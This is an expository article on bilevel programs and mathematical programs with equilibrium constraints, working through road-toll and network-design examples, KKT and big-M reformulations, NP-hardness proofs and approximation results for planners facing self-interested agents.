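# Planning for self-interested agents: two-level programs with equilibrium constraints, their complexity and their approximation

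## How a planning problem with an equilibrium inside it is written down

A two-level (or bilevel) program is an optimization problem in which some of the variables must solve a second problem, which depends on the values chosen for the other variables. It models anyone who sets terms for other people and is affected by how they respond. For example, a road authority sets tolls and drivers then pick their routes, or an employer sets a bonus scheme and the staff then decide how hard to work.

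The planner, or leader, moves first, and the agents, or followers, respond. Agents also respond to one another. For example, a driver's best route depends on where everybody else is driving. The planner therefore has to judge each possible toll or bonus by the equilibrium that follows it, which is a pattern of behaviour that no agent has a reason to leave. Finding the best toll or bonus is usually NP-hard, which means roughly that no fast method is likely to be exact in every case. Much of the research therefore looks for fast methods whose results are provably close to the best.

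### Two roads and a toll

Every morning, one unit of traffic, made up of a great many drivers, travels from one town to another. Road A takes 1 hour however many people use it. Road B takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes almost no time when empty and 1 hour when everybody uses it.

Without a toll, everybody ends up on road B. If even a few drivers stay on A, B takes less than an hour, and they would save time by switching. So every driver spends an hour on the road, and the total time is 1.

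Now let the planner charge a toll t on road B, measured in hours, so that a driver minds paying t exactly as much as sitting in the car for t hours longer. For a toll between 0 and 1, drivers shift between the roads until both cost the same. That happens when x + t = 1, or x = 1 − t. The drivers on B then spend x hours each and the rest spend 1 hour each, which makes the total time

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = (1 − t)² + t = 3/4 + (t − 1/2)².

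The sum leaves out the toll, because the toll only transfers money. The last form shows that the best toll is t = 1/2. At this toll, half the drivers take each road, and the total time is 3/4.

Total driving time has fallen by a quarter, but no driver is better off. Those on B drive for half an hour and pay the planner the equivalent of another half hour, while those on A still drive for an hour. The planner collects the entire gain, and the drivers benefit only if the planner returns it to them.

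The toll of 1/2 also equals the delay that one more driver on B imposes on the others there. Anjos and Neto (2026), in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, recall the classical result that such tolls, called marginal-cost tolls, can minimize the total travel time of a whole network under suitable assumptions on travel costs. But planners often can't toll every road at any level, or they want something other than short journeys. If the law caps the toll on B at a quarter of an hour, the lowest total time they can achieve is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. If they can toll only road A, no toll reduces the total time.

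### The general program

Write t for everything the planner sets, T for the permissible settings, x for the agents' behaviour and E(t) for the set of equilibria that can follow t. The planner's problem is then:

choose t in T to minimize F(t, x), where x must belong to E(t).

F is the planner's objective. In the example it was total travel time, and for a toll company it would be the negative of its revenue. The requirement that x belong to E(t) is the equilibrium constraint, and without it the problem would often be routine.

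The idea goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 altered Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model of two competing firms. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) works out both models. Suppose the two firms make the same product, and each item earns a profit of 12 minus their joint output. In Cournot's model, neither firm knows the other's choice when it makes its own, and each makes 4 items and earns 16. Stackelberg let one firm move first, knowing how its rival would react. That firm makes 6 items and earns 18, while the rival makes 3 and earns 9.

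The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its choice later. Once the rival has settled on 3 items, the leader would earn more by making 4.5 than by making 6 (20.25 against 18), but a rival who expected that switch would have made more than 3. Likewise, the calculation for a road toll holds only if the authority charges the toll it announced.

Optimization researchers took the subject up again in the 1970s, and they now usually call such a problem a "bilevel program". When the constraints describe an equilibrium, they also call it a "mathematical program with equilibrium constraints", or MPEC, a phrase that Zhi-Quan Luo, Jong-Shi Pang and Daniel Ralph used as the title of their 1996 monograph.

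Salas also offers a reading in which there is no game, only a planner with a model of the agents. This reading is useful because the mathematics takes E(t) as given. If the planner has misjudged how much drivers value their time, the planner will get an exact solution to a problem that doesn't match the real drivers.

### Nash and Wardrop equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Cournot's outcome of 4 items each is a Nash equilibrium because, if one firm makes 4, the other earns 16 by also making 4 and can't earn more with any other output.

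Traffic needs a variant, as the two-road example shows. Suppose that n haulage firms of equal size own all the traffic and there is no toll. Each firm wants to minimize the total hours of its own lorries. When a firm sends one more lorry down road B, its total rises by that lorry's journey time, x, plus the delay to its other lorries there, which equals the firm's own traffic on B. The firm stops adding lorries to B when this sum reaches 1, the journey time on road A. If all firms act alike, each has x/n on B, so x + x/n = 1 and x = n/(n + 1).

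A single firm therefore splits its fleet evenly and achieves the ideal total of 3/4 without any toll, because it bears all the delay it causes. Two firms put 2/3 of the traffic on B, and ten firms put 10/11 there. As the number of firms n grows, each firm's effect on the total shrinks toward zero and the share on B approaches 1, the same share as with individual drivers.

That limiting case is a Wardrop equilibrium, a traffic pattern of very many small drivers in which every used route is a cheapest route. Correa and Stier-Moses, in *Wardrop Equilibria*, credit the economist Frank Knight with first calling such a pattern an equilibrium, though it now bears Wardrop's name. In symbols, let π be the lowest cost of getting from a given origin to a given destination, tolls included. Then every route between them satisfies

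flow ≥ 0, cost − π ≥ 0, and flow · (cost − π) = 0.

The last equation is a complementarity condition, which requires at least one of two nonnegative quantities to be zero. Here it means that either nobody uses the route or no other route is cheaper.

In the 1950s Martin Beckmann and colleagues found a much better method than trial and error: the Wardrop equilibria are exactly the flows that minimize a function now called Beckmann's potential. Each road contributes to the potential the integral of its cost, travel time plus toll, from 0 to its actual flow f. Moving a small amount of traffic from one route to another changes the potential by that amount times the difference in cost between the routes. At a minimum no such move lowers the potential, so no used route can cost more than an alternative.

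For the two roads, the potential is x²/2 + t·x + (1 − x). Its slope is x + t − 1, which is zero at x = 1 − t, the same answer as before. So the drivers behave as if they were jointly minimizing the potential, which is different from total time. With no toll, the potential is lowest at x = 1, while total time, x² + 1 − x, is lowest at x = 1/2.

If travel times never fall as traffic rises, the potential is convex, so every local minimum is global, and standard methods find one quickly even on large networks. (If travel times strictly rise with traffic, the flow on each road is also unique.) The lower level is therefore easy to solve alone, but adding the planner's choice makes the problem harder. On the two roads, a toll of 0 gives x = 1 and a toll of 2 gives x = 0. The midpoint of these two pairs is a toll of 1 with x = 1/2, but a toll of 1 gives x = 0. The possible pairs of toll and equilibrium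 therefore form a bent line, with the bend at the toll where road B empties. A problem over such a set can have many local optima that are not global. Replacing the lower level by its optimality conditions, the usual first step, leaves a single-level problem but keeps the bend. Each further route can also be either used or empty, so the number of combinations can double with each one.

### When the agents are indifferent

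The general program has a gap in it. If several equilibria can follow the same t, the planner's result depends on which one occurs. Salas gives an example that fits on two lines (with the letters changed to match the ones above):

The planner chooses t to minimize |t| + x.
The agent chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimize −t·x.

If t is negative the agent picks x = 0, and if t is positive the agent picks x = 1. At t = 0 the agent doesn't care, and the planner's cost could be anything from 0 to 1.

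The optimistic version of a two-level program assumes that the agents give whichever of their possible responses is best for the planner. Here the planner then chooses t = 0, at a cost of 0. The pessimistic version assumes the worst response, so t = 0 has a cost of 1. The planner does better with t = −0.01, at a cost of 0.01, and better still with t = −0.001. No choice is best, because a negative t closer to 0 always has a lower cost.

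A practical planner could avoid this problem with a small incentive that makes the agent strictly prefer the right response, but such incentives aren't always available. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) give small game trees in which the follower is indifferent after every move of the leader. Suppose the leader's cost is 0 or 10 after move A and 4 or 5 after move B, depending on the follower's response. An optimistic leader plays A and a pessimistic one plays B. If we add a move M with cost 2 or 8, neither leader would choose it, yet M is the best move when the follower's response makes M cost 2 and A cost 10.

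Som and colleagues observe that game theorists more often work with the pessimistic version. Optimizers prefer the optimistic one, largely because it is easier. An optimistic planner can treat x as another variable to choose, as long as it stays within E(t). This preserves the overall optimum if a best response exists, but it can change which points are local optima, which matters for methods that only search locally. Anjos and Neto adopt the optimistic assumption for their tolls. The two versions coincide when travel times strictly rise with traffic and the planner cares only about the flow on each road.

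### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. Sudoku illustrates the difference, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*).

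*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is quick, but no known method finds such a list significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, a fast algorithm for finding 300 mutual strangers in any network could also find 300 mutual friends if we first swapped "friend" and "stranger". A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

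To prove that setting tolls is NP-hard, a researcher might start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition is an "or" of three simple statements. The researcher turns the list into a road network and shows that some toll scheme reaches a certain total travel time exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition. Beginners often get the direction backwards and turn the planning problem into the known hard problem, when the proof must turn the known hard problem into the planning problem.

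Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Fortnow, like most computer scientists, believes they differ, but he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. Hardness results for planning problems therefore carry the condition "unless P = NP". They also concern the worst case, so a planner with one particular road network may well be able to compute the best tolls.

An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time, though for years many researchers assumed that 3-SAT does. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026. It solves 3-SAT with n variables in a time whose exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n. That is still far beyond polynomial time, so the algorithm does not overturn any NP-hardness result. It also doesn't speed up some other NP-hard problems, such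 as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Coming provably close

An algorithm's approximation ratio is the worst-case factor between its result and the optimum, with the larger value divided by the smaller so that the ratio is at least 1. A ratio of 2 means that the algorithm's cost is at most twice the lowest possible, or that its revenue is at least half the highest possible. Proving such a ratio requires bounding how far the result is from an optimum that may itself be too hard to compute.

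The standard approach is relaxation, which means dropping or loosening some constraints until the problem is easy to solve. Every solution of the original problem is still feasible, so the relaxed problem's optimum is at least as good as the original optimum and bounds it.

The most common relaxation of a two-level program drops the equilibrium constraint and lets the planner dictate the routes. On the two roads, the planner would minimize x² + 1 − x and get 3/4 at x = 1/2. No toll can beat that, so a toll that achieves 3/4 must be optimal. The bound can also be loose. If the toll is capped at a quarter of an hour, the bound is still 3/4 but the true optimum is 13/16, and if there is a booth on road A alone, the true optimum is 1. When the planner is maximizing revenue, the relaxation gives no useful bound, because a planner who could dictate both routes and tolls could send everyone down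 road B and charge an arbitrarily high toll.

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest cost the planner could dictate. For the two roads without a toll, it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network where every travel time is affine, meaning it has the form αf + β for traffic f, with α and β nonnegative. There is a short proof. Let f be the equilibrium traffic on each road, g the traffic the planner would dictate, c(f) the travel time, and C the total time. Sums run over all roads.

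1. At the travel times of the equilibrium, every driver is already on a cheapest route. Rerouting everybody according to g, with travel times frozen, cannot lower the total, so C(f) = Σ c(f)·f ≤ Σ c(f)·g.
2. Since c(f) = c(g) + α(f − g), the right-hand side equals C(g) + Σ α(f − g)·g.
3. The product (f − g)·g is never more than f²/4, so the extra sum is at most a quarter of Σ αf², and hence at most C(f)/4.
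4. So C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, which rearranges to C(f) ≤ (4/3)·C(g).

Charging no tolls is therefore a trivial 4/3-approximation algorithm for choosing tolls to minimize total travel time on such networks. The resulting travel time is at most 4/3 of what the planner could achieve by dictating routes, and no tolls can do better than dictating routes. Many more sophisticated algorithms have proofs of the same form, which compare the solution with the optimum of a relaxation because the true optimum is unknown. The 4/3 ratio is also a baseline, since a method that guarantees only a ratio of 1.4 has a worse guarantee than charging no tolls.

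The relaxed solution often breaks one of the original rules. It must then be rounded, which means turned into a solution that obeys them at a bounded loss. Suppose the booth on road B accepts only coins worth a third of an hour. Ignoring this restriction gives t = 1/2. Rounding down to one coin gives a total time of 3/4 + (1/6)² = 7/9, which is worse than the relaxed optimum by a factor of 28/27, or under 4 percent. Rounding is trivial with one toll, but with hundreds of roads to open or close, rounding each one separately can ruin the solution, and the hard part is rounding them together.

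Some problems allow any ratio above 1, at a price in running time. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) reaches a ratio of 1 + ε for every ε above zero, and is fast for each fixed ε. In an efficient scheme (EPTAS) the accuracy no longer affects the power to which the input size n is raised. In a fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS) the running time is polynomial in 1/ε as well. Typical running times for n = 1,000 show how much the distinction matters:

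| Scheme | Typical running time | Steps for ε = 0.1 | Steps for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTAS | n^(1/ε) | 10^30 | 10^300 |
| EPTAS | 2^(1/ε) · n² | about 10^9 | about 10^36 |
| FPTAS | n²/ε | 10^7 | 10^8 |

A PTAS of this sort is useful more for showing how well the problem can be approximated than for solving it, whereas a planner could run an FPTAS in practice.

APX-hard problems are at the other end. They are NP-hard to approximate within some constant ratio above 1, so they have no PTAS unless P = NP. The constant can be very close to 1, such as 1.001, in which case the result does not rule out useful approximation algorithms.

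Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* on OpenAI's proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. It follows that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the one from semidefinite relaxation (a convex relaxation that replaces yes-or-no choices with vectors).

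## The simplest case: one linear program inside another

Drivers respond to a toll and also to one another. If we remove their effect on one another, leaving a single follower, and make every function linear, the planner's problem becomes one linear program inside another. A linear program minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and computers routinely solve ones with millions of variables. But the planner's problem is NP-hard even in this linear case.

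Let x now stand for the planner's choice and y for the follower's. The general form is:

The planner chooses x to minimize c·x + d·y, subject to linear constraints. The follower sees x and chooses y to minimize q·y, subject to Tx + Wy ≥ h.

T and W are tables of coefficients, and the other letters are lists of numbers. We assume the optimistic version.

### A response shaped like a tent

A small case already shows the trouble:

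The planner picks x between 0 and 3 to minimize y + 0.1x. The follower picks the largest y ≥ 0 with y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 4 − x.

The follower sets y to the smaller of its two upper bounds, so y = 1 + x until x reaches 1.5, where y is 2.5, and y = 4 − x after that. The graph of this response is shaped like a tent. The planner's cost is 1 + 1.1x on the left slope and 4 − 0.9x on the right. It rises from 1 at x = 0 to 2.65 at the peak, then falls to 1.3 at x = 3.

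Both ends are local optima, but only x = 0 is the global one. A planner who starts at x = 2 and improves in small steps ends up at x = 3, where the objective is 30 percent above its minimum. This can't happen in an ordinary linear program, because its feasible set is convex. Here the planner can only reach points on the roof of the tent, which is bent and therefore not convex.

If we drop the requirement that the follower's choice be optimal, every point under the roof becomes feasible. The best of these is x = 0 and y = 0, with an objective value of 0. This is a lower bound on the true optimal value of 1, but a bound of 0 gives no approximation ratio.

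### Replacing the follower by conditions

To use standard software, the planner has to write "y is the follower's best response" as ordinary constraints. The usual tool is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which attach a number called a multiplier to each of the follower's constraints. Let a be the multiplier of y ≤ 1 + x, and b that of y ≤ 4 − x. (The multiplier of y ≥ 0 is zero, because the follower can always reach at least 1.) The follower's constraints stay, and the new conditions are

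a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, a + b = 1,
a·(1 + x − y) = 0, b·(4 − x − y) = 0.

The brackets contain the slacks, the distances between y and its two bounds. The second line contains complementarity conditions, which require each multiplier or its slack to be zero.

These conditions force a best response. Since a + b = 1, every permissible y satisfies y = a·y + b·y ≤ a·(1 + x) + b·(4 − x). Complementarity makes the follower's y equal to this upper bound, so no permissible y is higher. On the left slope a = 1 and b = 0, on the right slope a = 0 and b = 1, and at the peak any nonnegative a and b that sum to 1 satisfy the conditions.

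The planner now chooses x, y, a and b together in a single-level program. The method extends to several followers, since the planner can impose the KKT conditions of all of them at once and so require a Nash equilibrium. GAMS's *Bilevel Programs*, part of the manual of a commercial modelling system, describes software that does this automatically. (For tolls there is another route, through the dual of Beckmann's potential.)

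The replacement is safe if the follower's problem is convex and its constraints satisfy a regularity condition, as linear constraints always do. Salas gives a convex example in which regularity fails. The planner minimizes (x − 1)² + y², and the follower minimizes x²·y subject to y² ≤ 0. The follower has to choose y = 0, so the planner's best choice is x = 1, with an objective value of 0. But the KKT conditions require x² + 2μy = 0 for some multiplier μ, and with y = 0 this forces x = 0. The single-level program therefore excludes the true solution and has an optimal value of 1. If the follower's problem isn't convex, the single-level program can instead include responses that are not the follower's best, because the KKT conditions can hold there too.

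When the follower's problem is linear, the single-level program always keeps the global optimum, but it can have new local optima. Suppose the planner's cost on the tent is y + 2x instead of y + 0.1x. The cost then rises from x = 0 to x = 3, so x = 0 is the planner's only local optimum. But the peak with a = 0 and b = 1 is also a local optimum of the single-level program, because any nearby solution has b above zero and must stay on the right slope, where the cost only goes up. The planner could still do better by moving slightly to the left. Salas sets an exercise on a similar tent.

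### The large constant M

Every complementarity condition is a choice between two equations. In 1981 Fortuny-Amat and McCarl expressed the choice with binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. For the tent, with binary variables z₁ and z₂ and a large constant M, the constraints are

a ≤ z₁, 1 + x − y ≤ M·(1 − z₁),
b ≤ z₂, 4 − x − y ≤ M·(1 − z₂).

If z₁ = 1, the slack in the first line must be zero. If z₁ = 0, a must be zero and the slack can be anything up to M. (The multipliers never exceed 1 here, but in general they need a large constant of their own.) The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist.

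M must be at least as large as the slacks at the solution. At x = 0 the follower picks y = 1, which is 3 below the bound 4 − x, so M = 3 works and the solver finds the true optimum of 1. M = 2 rules this point out. It leaves only the part of the left slope where 3 − 2x ≤ 2, or x ≥ 0.5, and the part of the right slope where x ≤ 2.5. The lowest remaining costs on the two slopes are 1.55 and 1.75, so a solver would report 1.55 as the proven optimum, which is 55 percent too high.

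One slack here is exactly 2, the largest value allowed, which is a clue, but a planner can't rely on such clues. Salas cites a counterexample by Pineda and Morales (2019) in which natural schemes for raising M step by step fail to find a correct value.

A large M also weakens the lower bounds on the objective that solvers use to discard cases. Solvers compute these bounds by letting z₁ and z₂ be fractions. On the tent, the bound is 1 for M = 3, which is exact. It falls to 0.5 for M = 4 and to 0 for M = 5 or more, which is no better than ignoring the follower's optimality. An enormous M also magnifies rounding errors. With M = 1,000,000,000, a solver that accepts 0.999999 as 1 will treat a slack of 1,000 as zero.

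In 2020 Kleinert and colleagues proved that checking whether a given M is large enough is co-NP-complete, which makes it about as hard as proving that a list of logical conditions can't be satisfied. They concluded that no fast general method could verify or compute a correct M unless P = NP. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, pointed out that the claim about computing M does not follow, because it may be easy to find a number that is certainly large enough even if it is hard to tell whether, say, 50 is.

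Buchheim then gave a formula for such a number, based on the fact that if ℓ equations have whole-number coefficients of at most L and right-hand sides of at most f, no corner of the feasible set has a coordinate above ℓ!·f·L^(ℓ−1). For ten equations with L = f = 10, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The formula settles the theoretical question, but numbers of this size are useless in a solver. Such large numbers are necessary in some problems, however. For example, if y₁ = 1 and each later variable is twice the one before, the fiftieth is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

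A solver can also do without M and branch on the complementarity conditions directly. On the tent this takes five linear programs:

1. Ignore complementarity. The cost is 0, at x = 0 and y = 0, but complementarity fails there.
2. Require y = 1 + x. The cost is 1, and a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy every condition.
3. Require a = 0 instead. The cost is 0 and complementarity still fails, so split again.
4. Require a = 0 and y = 4 − x. The cost is 1.3, which is worse than 1.
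5. Require a = 0 and b = 0. This contradicts a + b = 1.

So 1 is optimal. With m conditions, there can be up to 2^m cases. Salas considers neither method clearly better.

### Letting the products shrink

Another option is to treat the single-level program as a smooth nonlinear problem and give it to a general nonlinear solver. These solvers rely on regularity conditions, which ensure that the planner's program has well-behaved multipliers of its own. A common condition requires that some small change in the variables make every tight inequality hold strictly.

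Complementarity makes this impossible. If s is the slack paired with a, the condition is a ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and a·s ≤ 0. Room to spare would require a and s to be positive and their product to be negative. So the regularity condition fails at every feasible point, even though the follower's own linear program is regular. Replacing a·s ≤ 0 with a·s = 0 doesn't help, because where s is positive, a must stay at zero and has no room to spare.

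The usual remedy is to relax the constraint to a·s ≤ t for some small positive t, solve the problem, then reduce t and solve again, starting from the last solution. Both a and s can then be slightly positive, which usually restores regularity. On the tent, the lower bound from this relaxation is 0 for t = 1, 0.42 for t = 0.5, 0.90 for t = 0.1 and 0.99 for t = 0.01.

Starting with a large t can also steer the solver away from bad local optima. At t = 2 the whole area under the tent is feasible, so the solver goes to x = 0 and y = 0. As t shrinks, y rises to 1 while x stays at 0, which is the global optimum. But this is partly luck. If we lower the right-hand bound from 4 − x to 3.6 − x, the global optimum moves to x = 3, with an objective value of 0.9, but the method still starts at x = 0, stays there, and ends with a value of 1.

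### Why two levels are hard

A narrower tent is enough to prove NP-hardness. Let the planner choose x between 0 and 1, and let the follower pick the largest y with y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. The response is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between. If the planner's objective penalizes y heavily enough, the planner has to choose 0 or 1. The follower's response thus turns the continuous variable x into a yes-or-no decision, and n such tents give the planner n yes-or-no decisions.

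Salas uses this to translate the knapsack problem into a linear two-level program. The knapsack problem is to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible without exceeding a limit. With the numbers 4 and 7 and a limit of 9, the best choice is 7 alone. A planner who could take fractions would take the 7 and half of the 4 to reach 9, but the half makes the follower choose y = 0.5. For each unit of y, Salas subtracts one more than the square of the largest number, here 50, from the planner's total. Taking half of the 4 therefore adds 2 and subtracts 25. With this penalty, every fractional choice is worse than some whole one, so a fast algorithm for linear two-level programs would solve every knapsack problem.

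In 1985, Robert Jeroslow became the first to prove that the problem is NP-hard. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard later showed that it remains NP-hard when the follower's objective is exactly opposed to the planner's.

NP-hardness is a lower limit on difficulty, and for decades nobody had published a full proof that the problem is in NP. Values of x and y would show that an objective value of 5 is achievable, but it wasn't obvious that they could always be written down briefly. Buchheim's proof instead uses a basis as the certificate, meaning a selection of constraints that determines the follower's response. In the tent example, the two candidate bases give y = 1 + x and y = 4 − x. Once the basis is fixed, finding the planner's best x is an ordinary linear program, with optimum 1 for one basis and 1.3 for the other. All the hardness therefore comes from choosing among exponentially many bases.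 Buchheim also proves that the pessimistic version is in NP, using more bases in the certificate. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026) gives another proof for the optimistic version, using robust optimization. The problem is therefore NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

Counting bases also shows which cases are easy. If the follower has 3 variables and 100 constraints, at most 161,700 sets of 3 constraints can determine the response, and a computer can solve a linear program for each. For any fixed number of follower variables, the number of sets grows polynomially with the number of constraints, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The same is true for any fixed number of follower constraints. With 10 constraints, for example, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of tight and slack constraints to check.

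The general problem remains hard even if we only want a local optimum. Vicente, Savard and Júdice proved in 1994 that just checking whether a given point is a local optimum is NP-hard. Exponentially many pieces of the feasible set can meet at one point, and any of them might contain a direction that improves the objective.

### A planner with a single dial

Limiting the planner instead of the follower leaves the problem NP-complete, even if the planner sets only one number between 0 and 1. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) proved this in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level Variable*. Unless P = NP, the planner therefore cannot always find the best value efficiently by trying many values and keeping the best.

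Their proof hides n yes-or-no values in the digits of one number. Write the planner's choice θ in base 3, using only the digits 0 and 2, and let 2 stand for "true". The follower recovers the values one at a time. Starting from u = θ, each step works as follows:

| Where u lies | Value read off | Next u |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 0 | 3u |
| from 1/3 to 2/3 | 3u − 1 | 2 − 3u |
| above 2/3 | 1 | 3u − 2 |

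When u is exactly 2/3, the value is 1 and the next u is 0. For example, θ = 20/27 is 0.202 in base 3. It is above 2/3, so the first value is 1 and the next u is 2/9. That is below 1/3, so the second value is 0 and the next u is 2/3. The third value is therefore 1, and the follower has read "true, false, true".

Base 3 is simpler to use here than base 2 because the response of a linear follower with a unique best choice changes continuously. A binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, but in base 3 the response can rise from 0 to 1 across the middle third.

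The follower has to compute all this by solving a linear program. Minimizing s subject to s ≥ 0 and s ≥ 1.5u − 0.5 produces the larger of the two bounds. A second variable t does the same with the bounds 0 and 1.5u − 1, and 2(s − t) is then the value in the table's middle column. The follower must also give each digit priority over later ones, because otherwise it could gain by distorting an early digit to improve a later one. Sugishita and Carvalho enforce this order by giving earlier digits far larger weights, and they prove that the same weights, of manageable length, work for every θ.

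Additional linear constraints then evaluate a logical formula. For example, if p and q are 0 or 1, the constraints r ≥ p, r ≥ q, r ≤ p + q and r ≤ 1 force r to be 1 when "p or q" is true and 0 when it is false.

The planner maximizes the value of the whole formula minus a penalty if any digit falls in the middle third. The optimum is 1 if some assignment makes the formula true, and 0 otherwise.

Trying many values of θ fails because each assignment occupies an interval of length only 1/3ⁿ. With n = 50 yes-or-no values, a grid fine enough to hit every assignment would need about 7 × 10²³ points.

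The construction also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a finite approximation ratio for linear two-level programs in general. Such an algorithm would return a positive value whenever the optimum is 1, and so would reveal whether the formula can be true. A planning problem can be approximated within a finite ratio only if it has some special structure, such as the affine travel times behind the 4/3 bound.

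With a single dial, checking that a point is a global optimum is still co-NP-complete, but Sugishita and Carvalho give a polynomial algorithm that finds a local one. The planner's cost, as a function of x, consists of straight pieces. There may be exponentially many, but every kink between them is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have a limited number of digits. The algorithm runs as follows:

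1. Test both ends of the range. If either is a local optimum, return it.
2. Otherwise the cost falls as x moves inward from either end, so there is a valley in between. Compute the slopes on both sides of the midpoint.
3. If the midpoint is a local optimum, return it. If not, keep a half that must contain a valley, and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when the interval is so short that it can contain only one fraction of the permitted size. That fraction is a local optimum, and the method of continued fractions recovers it exactly.

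On the original tent the algorithm stops at step 1, and it may well return x = 3.

### When the follower's choices are whole numbers

Many followers must choose whole numbers, as when a firm decides whether to open a warehouse. The planner may then have no best choice, even when the follower is never indifferent. In an example from Salas, the planner picks x between 0 and 1 to minimize x − y, and the follower picks the smallest whole number y with y ≥ x. At x = 0 the follower picks 0, so x − y is 0. At x = 0.01 the follower picks 1, so x − y is −0.99. Smaller positive values of x bring x − y closer to −1, but it never reaches −1.

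Whole numbers also raise the complexity, because checking a proposed pair x and y means confirming that y is the follower's best response, which is itself an NP-hard problem. There are no KKT conditions to replace it. The problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose first level is NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether some choice passes a fast check, while at the second level the choice has to pass such a check for every possible reply. Here, the planner needs an x and a y such that no other permissible reply suits the follower better.

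Jeroslow proved in 1985 that the problem with binary variables is complete for the second level, meaning that it is as hard as anything there. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, extended this to general whole numbers, a question that had been open for over 40 years. Their results line up with the continuous case like this:

| Variables | General case | One planner variable | Fixed number of follower variables | Fixed number of follower constraints |
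|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Nonnegative whole numbers | second level | second level | NP-complete | second level |

Adding another decision-maker has a similar effect. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) proved in *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming* that each further level of continuous linear programs moves the problem up exactly one rung of the polynomial hierarchy. By this measure, a follower restricted to whole numbers makes the problem as hard as a continuous follower who has a continuous follower of their own.

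When the follower's variables are continuous, a planner can write the whole problem as one mixed-integer program and give it to a commercial solver. No such translation of reasonable size exists when the follower's variables must be whole numbers, unless the second level of the polynomial hierarchy collapses into NP, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

Relaxing the follower's integer constraints also may not give a bound on the planner's optimal value, because it can change the follower's choice. *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya, 2024) gives two examples in which the planner wants to minimize y and effectively has to choose x = 0. If the follower minimizes (3y − 2)², it picks y = 2/3 when fractions are allowed and y = 1 when they are not, so the relaxation lowers the planner's objective. If the follower minimizes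 (3y − 1)², it picks y = 1/3 and y = 0 respectively, so the relaxation raises the planner's objective. Relaxing only the planner's own constraints still gives a valid lower bound, because the follower's problem stays the same.

Solving the relaxed problem can still give a good choice for the planner. A common heuristic is to solve it, keep the planner's x, and then compute the follower's true whole-number response. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya prove that, for certain followers with convex quadratic objectives, the resulting cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the number of follower variables and on how stretched the quadratic function is. In their experiments, the error was far smaller than this bound.

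Sugishita and Carvalho note that even when the follower must choose whole numbers, the planner's problem is in NP if the follower's problem has a quickly recognizable structure that lets a fast algorithm solve it. One such structure is total unimodularity, a property of the constraint table which ensures that the corners of the feasible set have whole-number coordinates when the bounds are whole numbers. Finding a cheapest route through a road network has this property, so planning for a driver who must take one whole route is no harder, in this sense, than planning for one who could split across several.

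## Buying road capacity for drivers who choose their own routes

A planner who can't charge tolls can still influence drivers by deciding how much road to build. In the continuous network design problem, the planner buys capacity on a set of possible roads, and drivers then pick their own routes. The planner's goal is to minimize the sum of travel time and construction cost. The problem is NP-hard, but unlike linear two-level programs in general, it has fast approximation algorithms. For affine travel times, they always come within 20 percent of the optimum.

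Write f for the traffic on a road, z for its capacity and ℓ for the price of one unit of capacity. The travel time depends only on how full the road is, that is, on the ratio r = f/z, through an increasing function S. A road with no capacity has an infinite travel time, so nobody can use it. The planner's problem is:

choose z ≥ 0 to minimize Σ (S(f/z)·f + ℓ·z), where f is a Wardrop equilibrium for z.

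The sum runs over all roads, and time and money are in the same units. The traffic has several streams, each with its own origin, destination and volume. Traffic engineers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads for S, t·(1 + b·r⁴), where t is the travel time on the empty road and b is a constant.

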